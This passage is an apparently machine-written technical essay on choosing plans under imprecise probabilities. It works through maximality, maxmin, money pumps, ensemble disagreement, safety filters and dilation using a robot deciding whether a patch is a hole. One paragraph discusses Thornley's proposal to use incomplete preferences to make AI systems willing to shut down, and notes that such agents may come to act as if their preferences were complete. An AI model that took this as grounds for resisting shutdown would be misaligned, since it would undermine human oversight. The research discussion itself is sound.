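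Shrinking the credal set can reduce the number of plans each of the three tests permits, but never increase it. If the robot learned that the probability of "shadow" was at most 0.65, Detour would beat Plank throughout the remaining range, and Plank would no longer be maximal.

### Lotteries and richer opinions

Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the agent can choose any lottery over its plans. For example, once the robot may randomize, Plank is no longer maximal, because the lottery that crosses with probability 0.3 and otherwise detours beats it under both encoders. The two tests also agree if the agent has only two plans.

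Allowing lotteries also lengthens the list of permitted options. At a probability of 0.5, Cross and Detour are both worth 5, and so is every lottery between them. All these lotteries are E-admissible.

The agreement depends on the credal set being convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues study sets without this property in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022). Their agent starts from a list of options that somebody rejects and keeps every probability distribution that fits those rejections. Linear programs then determine which plans are E-admissible.

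Suppose an operator tells the robot in example B only that always detouring is wrong when it could trust the sensor or read it backwards. Trusting the sensor is worth more than the detour's 5 if the probability that the sensor is faithful is above 0.5, and reading it backwards is worth more than 5 if that probability is below 0.5. The instruction therefore rules out only a probability of 0.5. E-admissibility then excludes the detour, as instructed, because at every remaining probability one of the two ways to use the sensor beats it. Maximality still permits the detour, because neither way beats it at all of those probabilities.

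### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A robot in front of a patch has to act even if several plans are permitted. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms for both maximality and E-admissibility. De Bock prefers to read the permitted plans as the ones the agent has no grounds to reject, so the agent needs some other way to choose one.

Bewley proposes *inertia*, in which the agent keeps its current plan unless an alternative ranks above it. In example A, the outcome depends on which plan is current.

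| Current plan | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Cross | Crosses, because no plan ranks above it |
| Plank | Lays the plank, because no plan ranks above it |
| Detour | Detours, because no plan ranks above it |
| Wait | Switches to Detour, the only plan that ranks above it |

Bewley says that rationality is compatible with inertia but doesn't require it. If a robot has inertia, choosing its default is a safety decision. If the default is to keep driving, the robot crosses a patch that may well be a hole.

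Inertia is appropriate for options the agent did not foresee. An agent that can foresee an option should plan for it, even if it is unlikely. Bewley gives the example of a borrower who may later get the chance to insure against a low income. A borrower who ignores that chance when taking out the loan can end up with a plan that is worse, under every admissible probability, than borrowing slightly more and buying the insurance if it is offered.

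An agent can also pick arbitrarily from the permitted plans. This is simple, and for a single decision it is as defensible as the set of permitted plans itself. If the agent picks from the maximal plans, it may choose Plank, which a lottery beats under both encoders, so a robot that can randomize should pick from the E-admissible plans instead. Over several decisions, arbitrary picks can lead to a sure loss.

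Deferring to a person is a third possibility. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, report a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as incomparable when someone would pay a small price to postpone the choice. Whether deferral is a good plan depends on what the person knows and how many points the robot loses by asking. Suppose a remote operator can tell for certain whether the patch is a hole, and asking lowers the robot's score by *c* points. The robot then scores 10 − *c* by crossing if the patch is a shadow, or 5 − *c* by detouring if it is a hole.

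If *c* is below 1, asking beats every other plan at every probability from 0.3 to 0.8, so unanimity is enough for the robot to choose asking. If *c* is between 1 and 1.5, asking still beats Detour but is unranked against Cross. An averaging robot would also give up as much as 1.5 points for the answer if its probability for "shadow" is 0.7. A robot therefore doesn't need an incomplete ranking to ask for help, but an incomplete ranking does show an operator that the choice depends on a number for which the robot has no evidence.

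Finally, the agent can apply a second rule to the plans that remain. In Levi's theory, a plan must be E-admissible and then pass further tests that depend on the agent's values. In Hill's (2016) *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, preferences are indeterminate when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes of the decision. One of his two strategies for filling these gaps relies only on beliefs in which the agent is confident enough. A robot carrying a cheap parcel might rely on a range from 0.6 to 0.75, throughout which Cross is the best plan. If it were carrying urgent medicine, it might rely only on the wider range from 0.3 to 0.8, which leaves Cross and Detour unranked.

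### How caution turns unanimity into maxmin

Maxmin is one way to complete the unanimity ranking, and a theorem identifies the assumption that leads to it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the agent two rankings. The *objective* ranking contains the preferences that the agent can convince others are right, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The *subjective* ranking covers every pair and contains preferences that nobody can convince the agent are wrong.

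Two conditions connect the objective and subjective rankings. *Consistency* requires the subjective ranking to keep every preference in the objective one. *Default to certainty* requires the subjective ranking to place a constant plan, such as Detour, strictly above an uncertain plan whenever the objective ranking doesn't place the uncertain plan at least as high. Gilboa and colleagues prove that if the objective ranking follows the unanimity rule, and the subjective ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, both conditions hold exactly when the subjective ranking follows the maxmin rule with the same credal set.

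In Example A, Cross is worth between 3 and 8, so it is at least as good as a constant plan worth 3 at every admissible probability. At a probability of 0.3, Cross is worth less than a constant plan worth 3.01, so default to certainty ranks the constant plan higher. Cross therefore ranks level with a sure 3, its lowest value. By the same reasoning, Plank ranks level with a sure 3.9. The completed order, from best to worst, is Detour, Wait, Plank, Cross, which puts Wait second even though it is the only plan that the unanimity rule had excluded.

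This result depends mainly on default to certainty, a strong condition that makes the robot prefer a sure 3.01 to a plan that may be worth as much as 8. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such caution extreme. Without it, consistency alone allows maxmin with a smaller credal set. If the subjective ranking also has to satisfy the standard independence axiom, that set contains only one distribution, and the agent averages. Averaging with any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 is therefore also a consistent way to complete the ranking. An agent that accepts unanimity still has to choose between maxmin and averaging on other grounds.

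Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, restate the theorem as a procedure for advising a government. If every expert on a panel favours one policy, the government adopts it. If the experts disagree, it chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across the experts is highest. They point out that the government may regret its choice once the experts learn something new. To prevent this, they add experts whose opinions combine those of the original panel, until the set of opinions is rectangular with respect to what the panel may learn. The larger panel agrees less often, so unanimity leaves more policies unranked.

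### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no good rule connects imprecise probabilities to action. In his example, an agent learns that it will be offered two bets on a claim, one right after the other. Here the claim is that the patch is a hole. The agent cares only about money, and its probability for "hole" spans 10% to 80%.

| Plan | Gain if it is a hole | Gain if it is a shadow | Range of expected gain |
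|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Accept only bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent with an exact probability always accepts at least one bet, since bet A is favourable when the probability is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%. The imprecise agent cannot rank either bet against refusing it. If it may refuse either one, it may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational. According to Elga, Levi saw that his theory could permit this result and accepted it, because he thought the alternative would make an agent's probability judgments too rigid over time.

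If the agent ranks complete plans at the start, the unanimity rule excludes refusing both bets, because accepting both is better by $5 under every distribution. But suppose the agent has turned down bet A, planning to accept only bet B. When bet B arrives, accepting it is still unranked against refusing it, so it is unclear what obliges the agent to follow the plan rather than refuse both bets.

Elga considers several answers and rejects them all. The agent could evaluate bets at the midpoint of its range, 45%, but its evidence doesn't justify exact betting odds any more than it justifies an exact probability. It could narrow its range to between 60% and 80% after turning down bet A, so that bet B becomes attractive. But turning down a bet is no evidence about the patch, just as putting on a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Or it could stick to its plan, but Elga objects that the money at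 stake in bet B is the same whether or not somebody offered bet A earlier, so an agent that cares only about money can't have a reason to treat the two cases differently.

This last objection assumes that only future consequences can matter to a rational choice. Defenders of *resolute choice* reject that assumption because agents that keep to their plans can do better by their own standards than agents that reconsider at every step. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply in *Erkenntnis*, also disputes Elga's principle for sequences of choices. Elga can answer that a useful habit isn't necessarily a requirement of reason. But a robot's designer only needs the habit to be useful. The robot can store its plan and carry it out, and it then never gives up the $5. Elga's argument therefore counts against agents that decide afresh at each step, and much less against using unanimity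 to rank plans before the first step.

Inertia doesn't help when the bets arrive unexpectedly, because an agent whose default is not to bet refuses each one and misses the gain.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdraws part of his earlier argument, conceding that a maxmin agent with foresight accepts both bets. The agent expects that if it takes bet A, it will also take bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 while bet A alone could have an expected loss. If it turns down bet A, it will turn down bet B too and gain nothing. Elga also notes, as a drawback, that maxmin agents sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

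### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. With an incomplete ranking, two trades are enough. Suppose the robot plans to detour. Somebody offers to exchange Detour for Cross, and the robot may agree because the two are unranked. It may then agree to exchange Cross for Wait, because those are unranked too. The robot has now exchanged Detour for Wait, which is one point worse under every encoder.

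John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do lead to such dominated strategies. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued the opposite, using the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. That agent is using inertia, which blocks the money pump at the first trade because Cross doesn't rank above Detour. Bewley defends incomplete preferences in the same way, arguing that a series of exchanges can't end in a loss if every exchange has to be an improvement and the ranking is transitive.

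Petersen's reply to Wentworth and Lorell, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), separates forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require each trade, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit it. The robot's two trades are non-forcing. Forcing pumps can't exploit an agent that has a transitive ranking and knows what each trade leads to, even if the agent never looks ahead. For non-forcing pumps, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at that point and discards any that another available plan beat earlier.

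| Rule | Detour for Cross | Cross for Wait | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any permitted trade | May accept | May accept | Possibly Wait |
| Inertia | Refuses | – | Detour |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | May accept | Refuses, because Detour beat Wait | Detour or Cross |

Petersen proves that agents that follow this rule never choose a plan that another available plan beats. The proof covers agents that make a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It also covers agents that reason backwards from the end of the problem, without that condition.

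The rule also handles Elga's bets. An agent that has turned down bet A must accept bet B, because at the start accepting both was better than refusing both. But this is the planning answer that Elga rejected, since the agent's past options now affect what it may do. The agent has to remember those options to avoid the loss.

Petersen's proofs assume exact probabilities and attribute incomplete preferences to the agent's tastes, so applying these results to encoders also requires care. In the trades above, the robot learns nothing between offers, so the rule works the same way. When observations arrive between steps, the credal set changes and can widen, an effect called dilation.

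An agent that follows this rule may still end up behaving as if its ranking were complete. Once the robot has exchanged Detour for Cross, it will reliably refuse Wait, and an observer could conclude that it prefers Cross to Wait. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and answers that, in refusing Wait, the robot is carrying out a choice it made among plans that were all permitted at the start. If it faced the same three plans again, it might choose Detour. Petersen also proves that if an agent doesn't know in advance which options may appear, some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it makes.

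How much this helps depends on why someone wants an incomplete ranking. Petersen wrote in support of Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in AI systems' preferences to make them willing to shut down. If the aim is only to rank plans honestly, it is enough that several are permitted before the agent starts. But the agent's behaviour under the plan it picked matters more for someone who wants to influence what it does afterwards, and once it has picked, it may act just as an agent with a complete ranking would.

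## Where the candidate encoders come from and whether a wrong one shows

Every rule for ranking plans needs a set of candidate encoders, and no rule is reliable if all the encoders in the set make the same mistake. Engineers can build the set from expert opinion, statistical estimates or several trained networks.

### Building the set

The simplest candidate set is a list of models written by experts, as in the bird-conservation problem. Experts can include possibilities that don't appear in any data, such as a crossed wire. But experts who learned from the same handbook may share its mistakes, and a short list leaves out all the models that fall between its entries.

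If the agent has labelled examples, the set can instead be a *confidence region*, which contains every observation function that fits the examples reasonably well. Suppose engineers photograph 200 holes and 800 shadows on overcast days, and 180 of the holes and 40 of the shadows have sharp edges. The estimated rate of sharp edges is 90% for holes (95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%) and 5% for shadows (about 3.5% to 6.5%). If one dark patch in five is a hole, every observation function in this region gives a sharp-edged patch a probability between 0.77 and 0.87 of being a hole. With the utilities from example A, the detour is the best plan under every candidate, so every rule selects it.

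This region accounts only for chance in which patches the engineers photographed. Under a low sun, 90% of shadows have sharp edges, which is far outside the region, and the correct probability of a hole is 0.20. More overcast photographs would only shrink the region around the wrong answer. The engineers also need labels from some source other than the encoder to know which patches are holes.

An image encoder can have millions of parameters, which makes such a region impractical to compute. Engineers usually use a *deep ensemble* instead, a group of separately trained networks with the same design. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains that the members differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. Engineers take the average of the members' outputs as the prediction and the spread, or *disagreement*, as a measure of uncertainty.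 If the members learn very similar solutions, the spread is narrow even when they are all wrong. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement was a poor way to detect unfamiliar images for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Ensembles that share an encoder

Many robots plan with a *world model*, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define as a learned representation of how an environment changes. In the systems discussed here, the encoder's output for an image *o* is a list of numbers e(o), called the *latent state*. A predictor then estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action *a*. To measure uncertainty, engineers often keep one encoder and train K predictors. Disagreement is then the spread of

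f_1(e(o), a), …, f_K(e(o), a)

As a candidate set, this ensemble contains K transition functions but only one encoder, so the image affects the predictions only through e(o). If the encoder gives a hole and a shadow the same latent state, every predictor gets the same input for both, and the predictors disagree by the same amount. The predictors are also trained to match the encoding of the next image, so if the encoder consistently encodes holes as shadows, every predictor learns that mistake.

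*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) makes the same point about networks that share a feature extractor. Such an ensemble lacks the disagreement that comes from extracting different features, so it should be weak at detecting inputs that the shared extractor can't represent.

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how much error such models share. They took existing world models and trained the predictors further, using three random seeds for each of three training recipes. For each plan, they rescaled the three models' costs to a common mean and spread, then averaged them with equal weights. The average chose better plans than a single model in 16 of 18 configurations, and a version that also penalized disagreement between the models did so in 12. On PushT,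 a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the version with the penalty raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%.

The gains were small because the models made similar mistakes. Between models from the same recipe, the correlation of errors on the best plans ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging three models leaves (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%, of the error variance, so the typical error shrinks by only 7%. An unlimited number of models would shrink it by 11%. Models from different recipes had less correlated errors, and combining them gave somewhat larger gains, although none of the differences was significant on its own. All the models used the same encoder, so averaging could not remove its errors.

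### The slippery floor

Engineers use disagreement to detect when a planner's model no longer applies. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether this works on PushT. They trained three predictors on the output of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that they left unchanged. Each predictor received the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action, so it could learn about the block's motion only from the frames.

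Disagreement is a distance between latent states, which may not correspond to any physical distance. The researchers therefore trained a *probe*, a small network that estimates the block's position from a latent state. They applied it to each prediction and compared its estimate with the block's true position in the simulator. On held-out data, the probe was off by 2.7 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide.

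Each condition has 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair have the same starting state and actions, but something was changed partway through one of them. The table shows each measure in the changed rollouts as a multiple of its value in the unchanged ones. "Surprise" is the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the observed frame.

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
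|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding when it would normally have stopped. Physical error nearly tripled, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in 2% of the slippery-floor rollouts. The shove row covers the moment of the shove, before it could appear in the predictors' inputs. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was 0.74 times its usual level. Changing the lighting raised disagreement the most, although it had no effect on the physics.

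Disagreement was more useful under normal conditions. One step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But planners imagine many steps ahead, and by the 15th step the correlation had fallen to 0.22. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem in another kind of world model. Over long imagined sequences, the latent state drifted towards regions familiar from training, so disagreement shrank even as the predictions moved away from the truth.

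On the slippery floor, the fault was in the predictors, not the encoder. A simple classifier given the encoder's output for three frames could distinguish slippery from normal rollouts with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the output carried signs of the change. The predictors did not use them. Khan and Šiljak showed this by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, this raised the three predictors' errors by less than 3%, and the original, fully trained predictor did slightly better without the motion. Using frames from a different rollout raised errors by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the frames but not the block's motion. In training, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next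 frame.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this fault. They are right about the slippery floor, because extra encoders don't help if every predictor ignores motion. But the encoder located the block well, so the experiment had no wrong encoder to detect. It doesn't show that different encoders would agree when one of them encodes a hole as a shadow.

Another result suggests that a different encoder could sometimes help. For the friction change, the classifier scored only 0.60 on the encoder's output but 0.88 on raw pixels. The encoder had lost much of the evidence of the change, which another encoder might have kept.

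The study covers only one task. The three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the original, so the alarm rates could change with more training.

### Does disagreement make plans safer?

An ensemble can predict better than a single model and still lead to worse plans. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that used lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to cross an arena with 12 obstacles. When predicting ten steps ahead, an ensemble of three networks had a mean squared error of 0.898, compared with 1.470 for a single learned model. Yet the robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with the ensemble and 14% with the single model.

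Wang also added a penalty for plans on which the models disagreed. Collisions rose from 26% without the penalty to 34% with the heaviest one. Disagreement was high where the surroundings were ambiguous or the training data sparse, and it had little to do with distance to obstacles. The penalty therefore favoured predictable routes over safe ones. A penalty based on the predicted distance to obstacles cut collisions to 1%, and one based on a network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. An agent that cares about a hidden state may have no comparable sensor and no record of past failures. The study used no camera images and didn't compare encoders.

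Disagreement worked better in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). A *safety filter* checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces any that seems likely to lead to failure. Their filter also counts high disagreement among predictors as a failure. They set the threshold for high disagreement by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out runs to choose a level that similar new runs will rarely exceed. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions for a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

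| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter that used disagreement also reduced failures on a real arm that was playing Jenga.

These results are compatible with the slippery floor case. When an arm tries an unusual movement, the predictors get an input unlike their training data and are likely to disagree. On a slippery floor, the images and actions still look familiar, and only the consequences of the actions change. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. Their predictors also share one encoder, so the results don't show that disagreement can reveal a wrong encoder.

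### Comparing predictions with what happens

An agent can also wait for the next image and measure how wrong its prediction was. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on the error

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

where ẑ_t is the predicted latent state and z_t is the one the encoder infers once the image arrives. The filter uses past errors to choose a radius, then judges the next action by the least safe latent state within that radius of the prediction. This is maxmin over a set that grows when predictions fail and shrinks when they succeed. Cao and Bansal aimed for a radius that errors would exceed on 20% of steps, and they capped its size to keep the filter from becoming too cautious.

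In one simulation, a car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement measure used by Seo and colleagues stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Both filters prevented many failures when a sudden jerk could have knocked the tomato out of the dustpan. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as its best rival.

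Prediction error is available only after the agent has acted, so it can't directly rank plans the agent is still considering. It can also miss a wrong encoder, because z_t and ẑ_t both depend on the same encoder. It can reveal an encoder whose outputs are inconsistent, such as one that labels a patch "shadow" from a distance and "hole" from nearby, but not one that is consistently wrong, like the inverted sensor in example B.

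A second vision system can provide a more independent check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, trained a network to estimate from a world model's prediction where parts of an object would really end up. The training labels came from separate programs that find and track objects in video, so the network could learn how the world model's predictions tend to be wrong. It returns a probability for each location instead of a single position. In a simulated block-lifting task, ranking plans by these probabilities succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, against 59.8% for a method that used one predicted position per point. This check would still miss any mistake that the tracking programs and the world model shared.

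### Do distances rank plans as the world does?

Many planners encode a picture of the goal and choose the plan whose predicted latent state is closest to it, without ever converting a latent state into a label such as "hole". Even an encoder that loses no information can mislead such a planner by placing a bad outcome near the goal. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the plan that seems closer to the goal fails and one that seems farther away succeeds.

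Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, propose a direct test of how well latent distances order plans. They choose a start and a goal, draw 64 random plans, and score each plan by its predicted latent distance from the goal. They then run each plan in a simulator and measure the real distance. The test result is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 start-goal pairs.

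They also derive a condition under which the order must be correct. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and the predictor's error is at most ε. A plan with real cost *c* then has a latent cost between μc − ε and Lc + ε. Plan *i* is therefore certain to rank ahead of plan *j* if

μc_j > Lc_i + 2ε

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a plan with a real cost of 1 is guaranteed to rank ahead only of plans that cost more than 3. Good plans often have similar costs, so the guarantee may not cover the choices that matter most.

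The researchers applied the test to several versions of a world model on PushT, each with its own encoder.

| Version | Rank correlation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term that keeps latent states spread out | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| Standard | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Also trained to infer the action between two states | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Also trained to infer the action that leads towards a goal | 0.41 | 92.7% |

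Simple networks could read the task's main quantities almost equally well from the last three versions. A test of what information the encoder contained would therefore have missed the large differences in planning. Rank correlation did better, but it didn't separate the last two versions. Among the 30 best plans at the end of a search, it was slightly negative for the first version and close to zero for the others. The researchers trained each version only once.

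Prediction error is a weaker test. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, further training reduced prediction error in all 18 configurations but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. Much of the error was the same for every plan, so reducing that part didn't change the choice.

An engineer could use rank correlation to remove bad encoders from a candidate set before deployment. This requires true costs from a simulator or real trials, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

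### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to rank plans across a set of different encoders when one of them is wrong. Khan and Šiljak list an ensemble of different encoders as a next step. Wang and colleagues varied the encoder, but their planner used only one at a time.

Researchers have compared encoders for purposes other than ranking plans. *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement* (2024) uses disagreement among several state encoders to decide where an agent should explore. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) trains a set of deliberately different encoders, typically five, to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) measures how much three image encoders agree on photographs, including deliberately corrupted ones.

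The method of Lu and colleagues could be adapted to fill the gap. They run a fixed list of plans in a simulator to see how each turns out, then score the same list with each model. Researchers could do this with several independently trained encoders, repaint the scene so that one of them encodes shadows as holes, and compare the plans chosen by averaging, maxmin and minimax regret. They could also count how often all the encoders make the same mistake, because then none of the rules would have a correct candidate to work with.

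## How new evidence changes the ranking, and how a sender can exploit it

An agent that doubts its encoder can often gather more evidence. The robot can prod a patch with a stick, photograph it from another angle or ask an operator. The rules for ranking plans give different values to such evidence, and under some of them an agent turns down evidence that takes no time or effort to get. Someone who controls what the agent observes can sometimes use this weakness to steer its decisions.

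### The price of a test

Suppose the robot in example A can buy a perfect test of its encoder. The result, like an answer from the remote operator, lets the robot cross shadows and detour around holes. The robot will pay at most the price at which testing ranks equal to its best plan without the test.

| Rule | Best plan without the test | With a free test | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, 0.7 for "shadow" | Cross, worth 7 | Worth 8.5 | 1.5 |
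| Maxmin over both encoders | Detour, guarantees 5 | Guarantees 5 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Plank, largest regret 4 | Regret 0 | 4 |
| Minimax regret with lotteries | Coin toss between Cross and Detour, largest regret 2.5 | Regret 0 | 2.5 |

The test changes the maxmin robot's action only if the patch is a shadow. It doesn't raise the robot's guarantee, because that depends on the score when the patch is a hole, and the robot would have detoured then anyway. If the test is right 90% of the time, a robot that follows the result averages 9.5 over a shadow and 4.5 over a hole. The averaging robot would give up as much as 1 point to run this test. The maxmin robot would ignore the result even if running the test took no points, because always detouring guarantees 5, which is more than the 4.5 it would average over a hole by following the test.

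The maxmin robot won't give up any points for the test because its credal set contains every probability. If it knows that the probability of "shadow" is between 0.3 and 0.8, its worst-case expected value with a free test is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, and it will give up to 1.5 points for the test.

The most an averaging robot will pay for the test depends on its prior. If it assigns probability *q* to "shadow", it will pay up to 5(1 − *q*) when *q* is at least 0.5 and up to 5*q* otherwise. This limit peaks at 2.5 when *q* is 0.5, which is also the most a minimax-regret robot will pay if it can randomize. The limits match because, by a standard theorem about zero-sum games, such a robot will pay as much as an averaging robot would under the prior that makes the test most valuable.

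Without lotteries, a robot that uses minimax regret can overpay for a test. At a price of 3.9, buying the test scores 6.1 over a shadow and 1.1 over a hole. Laying the plank scores 6 and 3, so it has the higher expected score unless a shadow is at least 95% likely. But the plank's largest regret is 4 and the test's is 3.9, so the robot buys the test.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives a general definition of the value of evidence to a maxmin agent. The agent chooses in advance an action for each possible result of an experiment, and the experiment's value is the highest worst-case expected utility that any such plan achieves. The paper proves that, under its measure of the amount of information, each extra unit adds no more value than the one before. Free evidence can never lower the agent's value under this definition, because the agent can plan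 to ignore the result. But once a maxmin agent has seen the result, it may no longer want to carry out its plan.

### When looking makes the robot worse off

We can reuse example B, where the sensor is either faithful or inverted, but lower the value of the detour from 5 to 4. Crossing is still worth 10 over a shadow and 0 over a hole, and half the patches are holes. The robot has no information about how likely the sensor is to be faithful, so its credal set allows every probability from 0 to 1.

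| Stage | Value of Cross | Value of Detour | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 5 | 4 | Cross |
| After "shadow" | 0 to 10 | 4 | Detour |
| After "hole" | 0 to 10 | 4 | Detour |

Before the reading, Cross is worth 5 whichever sensor the robot has, because half the patches are holes. Once the sensor prints "shadow", the patch is certainly a shadow if the sensor is faithful and certainly a hole if it is inverted. The lowest value of Cross falls to 0, so the robot detours. The reading "hole" has the same effect. The robot can therefore work out in advance that it will detour after either reading, and it would give up as much as 1 point to keep the sensor switched off.

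Statisticians call this effect *dilation*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines an observation as dilating an event if every possible result widens the event's range of probabilities to contain the old range. In example B, the probability of a hole goes from exactly 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1.

Milder doubt also reverses the plan. If the probability that the sensor is faithful lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the probability of a shadow lies in the same range after the reading "shadow". After "hole", it lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The lowest values of Cross are 3 and 2 respectively, so the robot still detours after either reading. It keeps crossing after both readings only if the whole range for the probability that the sensor is faithful lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

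An averaging robot doesn't have this problem, because its later choices agree with its best initial plan. If it gives "faithful" a probability of 0.7, it crosses after reading "shadow", for an expected score of 7, and detours after reading "hole", for a score of 4. Looking first therefore gives an expected score of 5.5, half a point more than crossing without looking. If it gives "faithful" a probability of 0.5, looking doesn't change its expected score.

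*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows how much dilation can reduce accuracy. It considers an agent that knows how common a state is, but not how a signal relates to it, and must guess whether the state is present. After any signal, the probability of the state could be anything from 0 to 1, so the minimax choice is to toss a fair coin. If the state is present 95% of the time, an agent that ignores the signal can be right 95% of the time, while one that uses it is right half the time.

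Some other rules also lead to reversals in example B. A robot that uses minimax regret chooses Cross before the reading. Afterwards, crossing risks a regret of 4 and detouring a regret of 6, so the robot still crosses if it can't randomize. If it can, it crosses with probability 0.6, which lowers its average payoff from 5 to 4.6. A robot that uses the smooth rule with a square root and equal probabilities for the two sensors values Cross at only 2.5 after either reading, so it detours.

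The robot could try to avoid dilation by dropping some candidates when it updates. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, compares two standard methods. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, while maximum likelihood updating applies it only to those that gave the observation the highest probability. Kovach proposes a compromise that keeps every distribution that gave the observation at least a chosen fraction of that highest probability. Dropping candidates can help when they differ in how well they predicted the observation. In example B, both sensors give each reading a probability of one half, so all three methods keep both sensors and the robot still detours.

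Whether the robot should use the reading depends on what it is guarding against. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie picks before the observation, the agent should follow the best plan made in advance, which may ignore the observation. If the bookie picks after seeing the observation, the agent should condition on it. In example B, the patch and the wiring are both settled before the sensor prints anything, so the first case applies and the robot does better to ignore the reading.

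### Keeping to the plan

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after each observation, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. The maxmin robot in example B is not, because it plans to cross but then takes a detour.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate the problem with a variant of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the subject whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the subject wins 1 for correctly betting on black or red. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays 0, and in the other it pays 1 whatever the bet. The subject uses maxmin and puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12.

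| Version | Lowest value of betting on black | Lowest value of betting on red | Plan at the start | Choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Black | Black |
| Yellow pays 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | Red | Black |

Once the subject learns that the ball isn't yellow, full Bayesian updating puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black is now worth at least 0.44, and a bet on red at least 0.43. The payoff for yellow no longer matters, so the subject bets on black in both versions and abandons the plan in the second.

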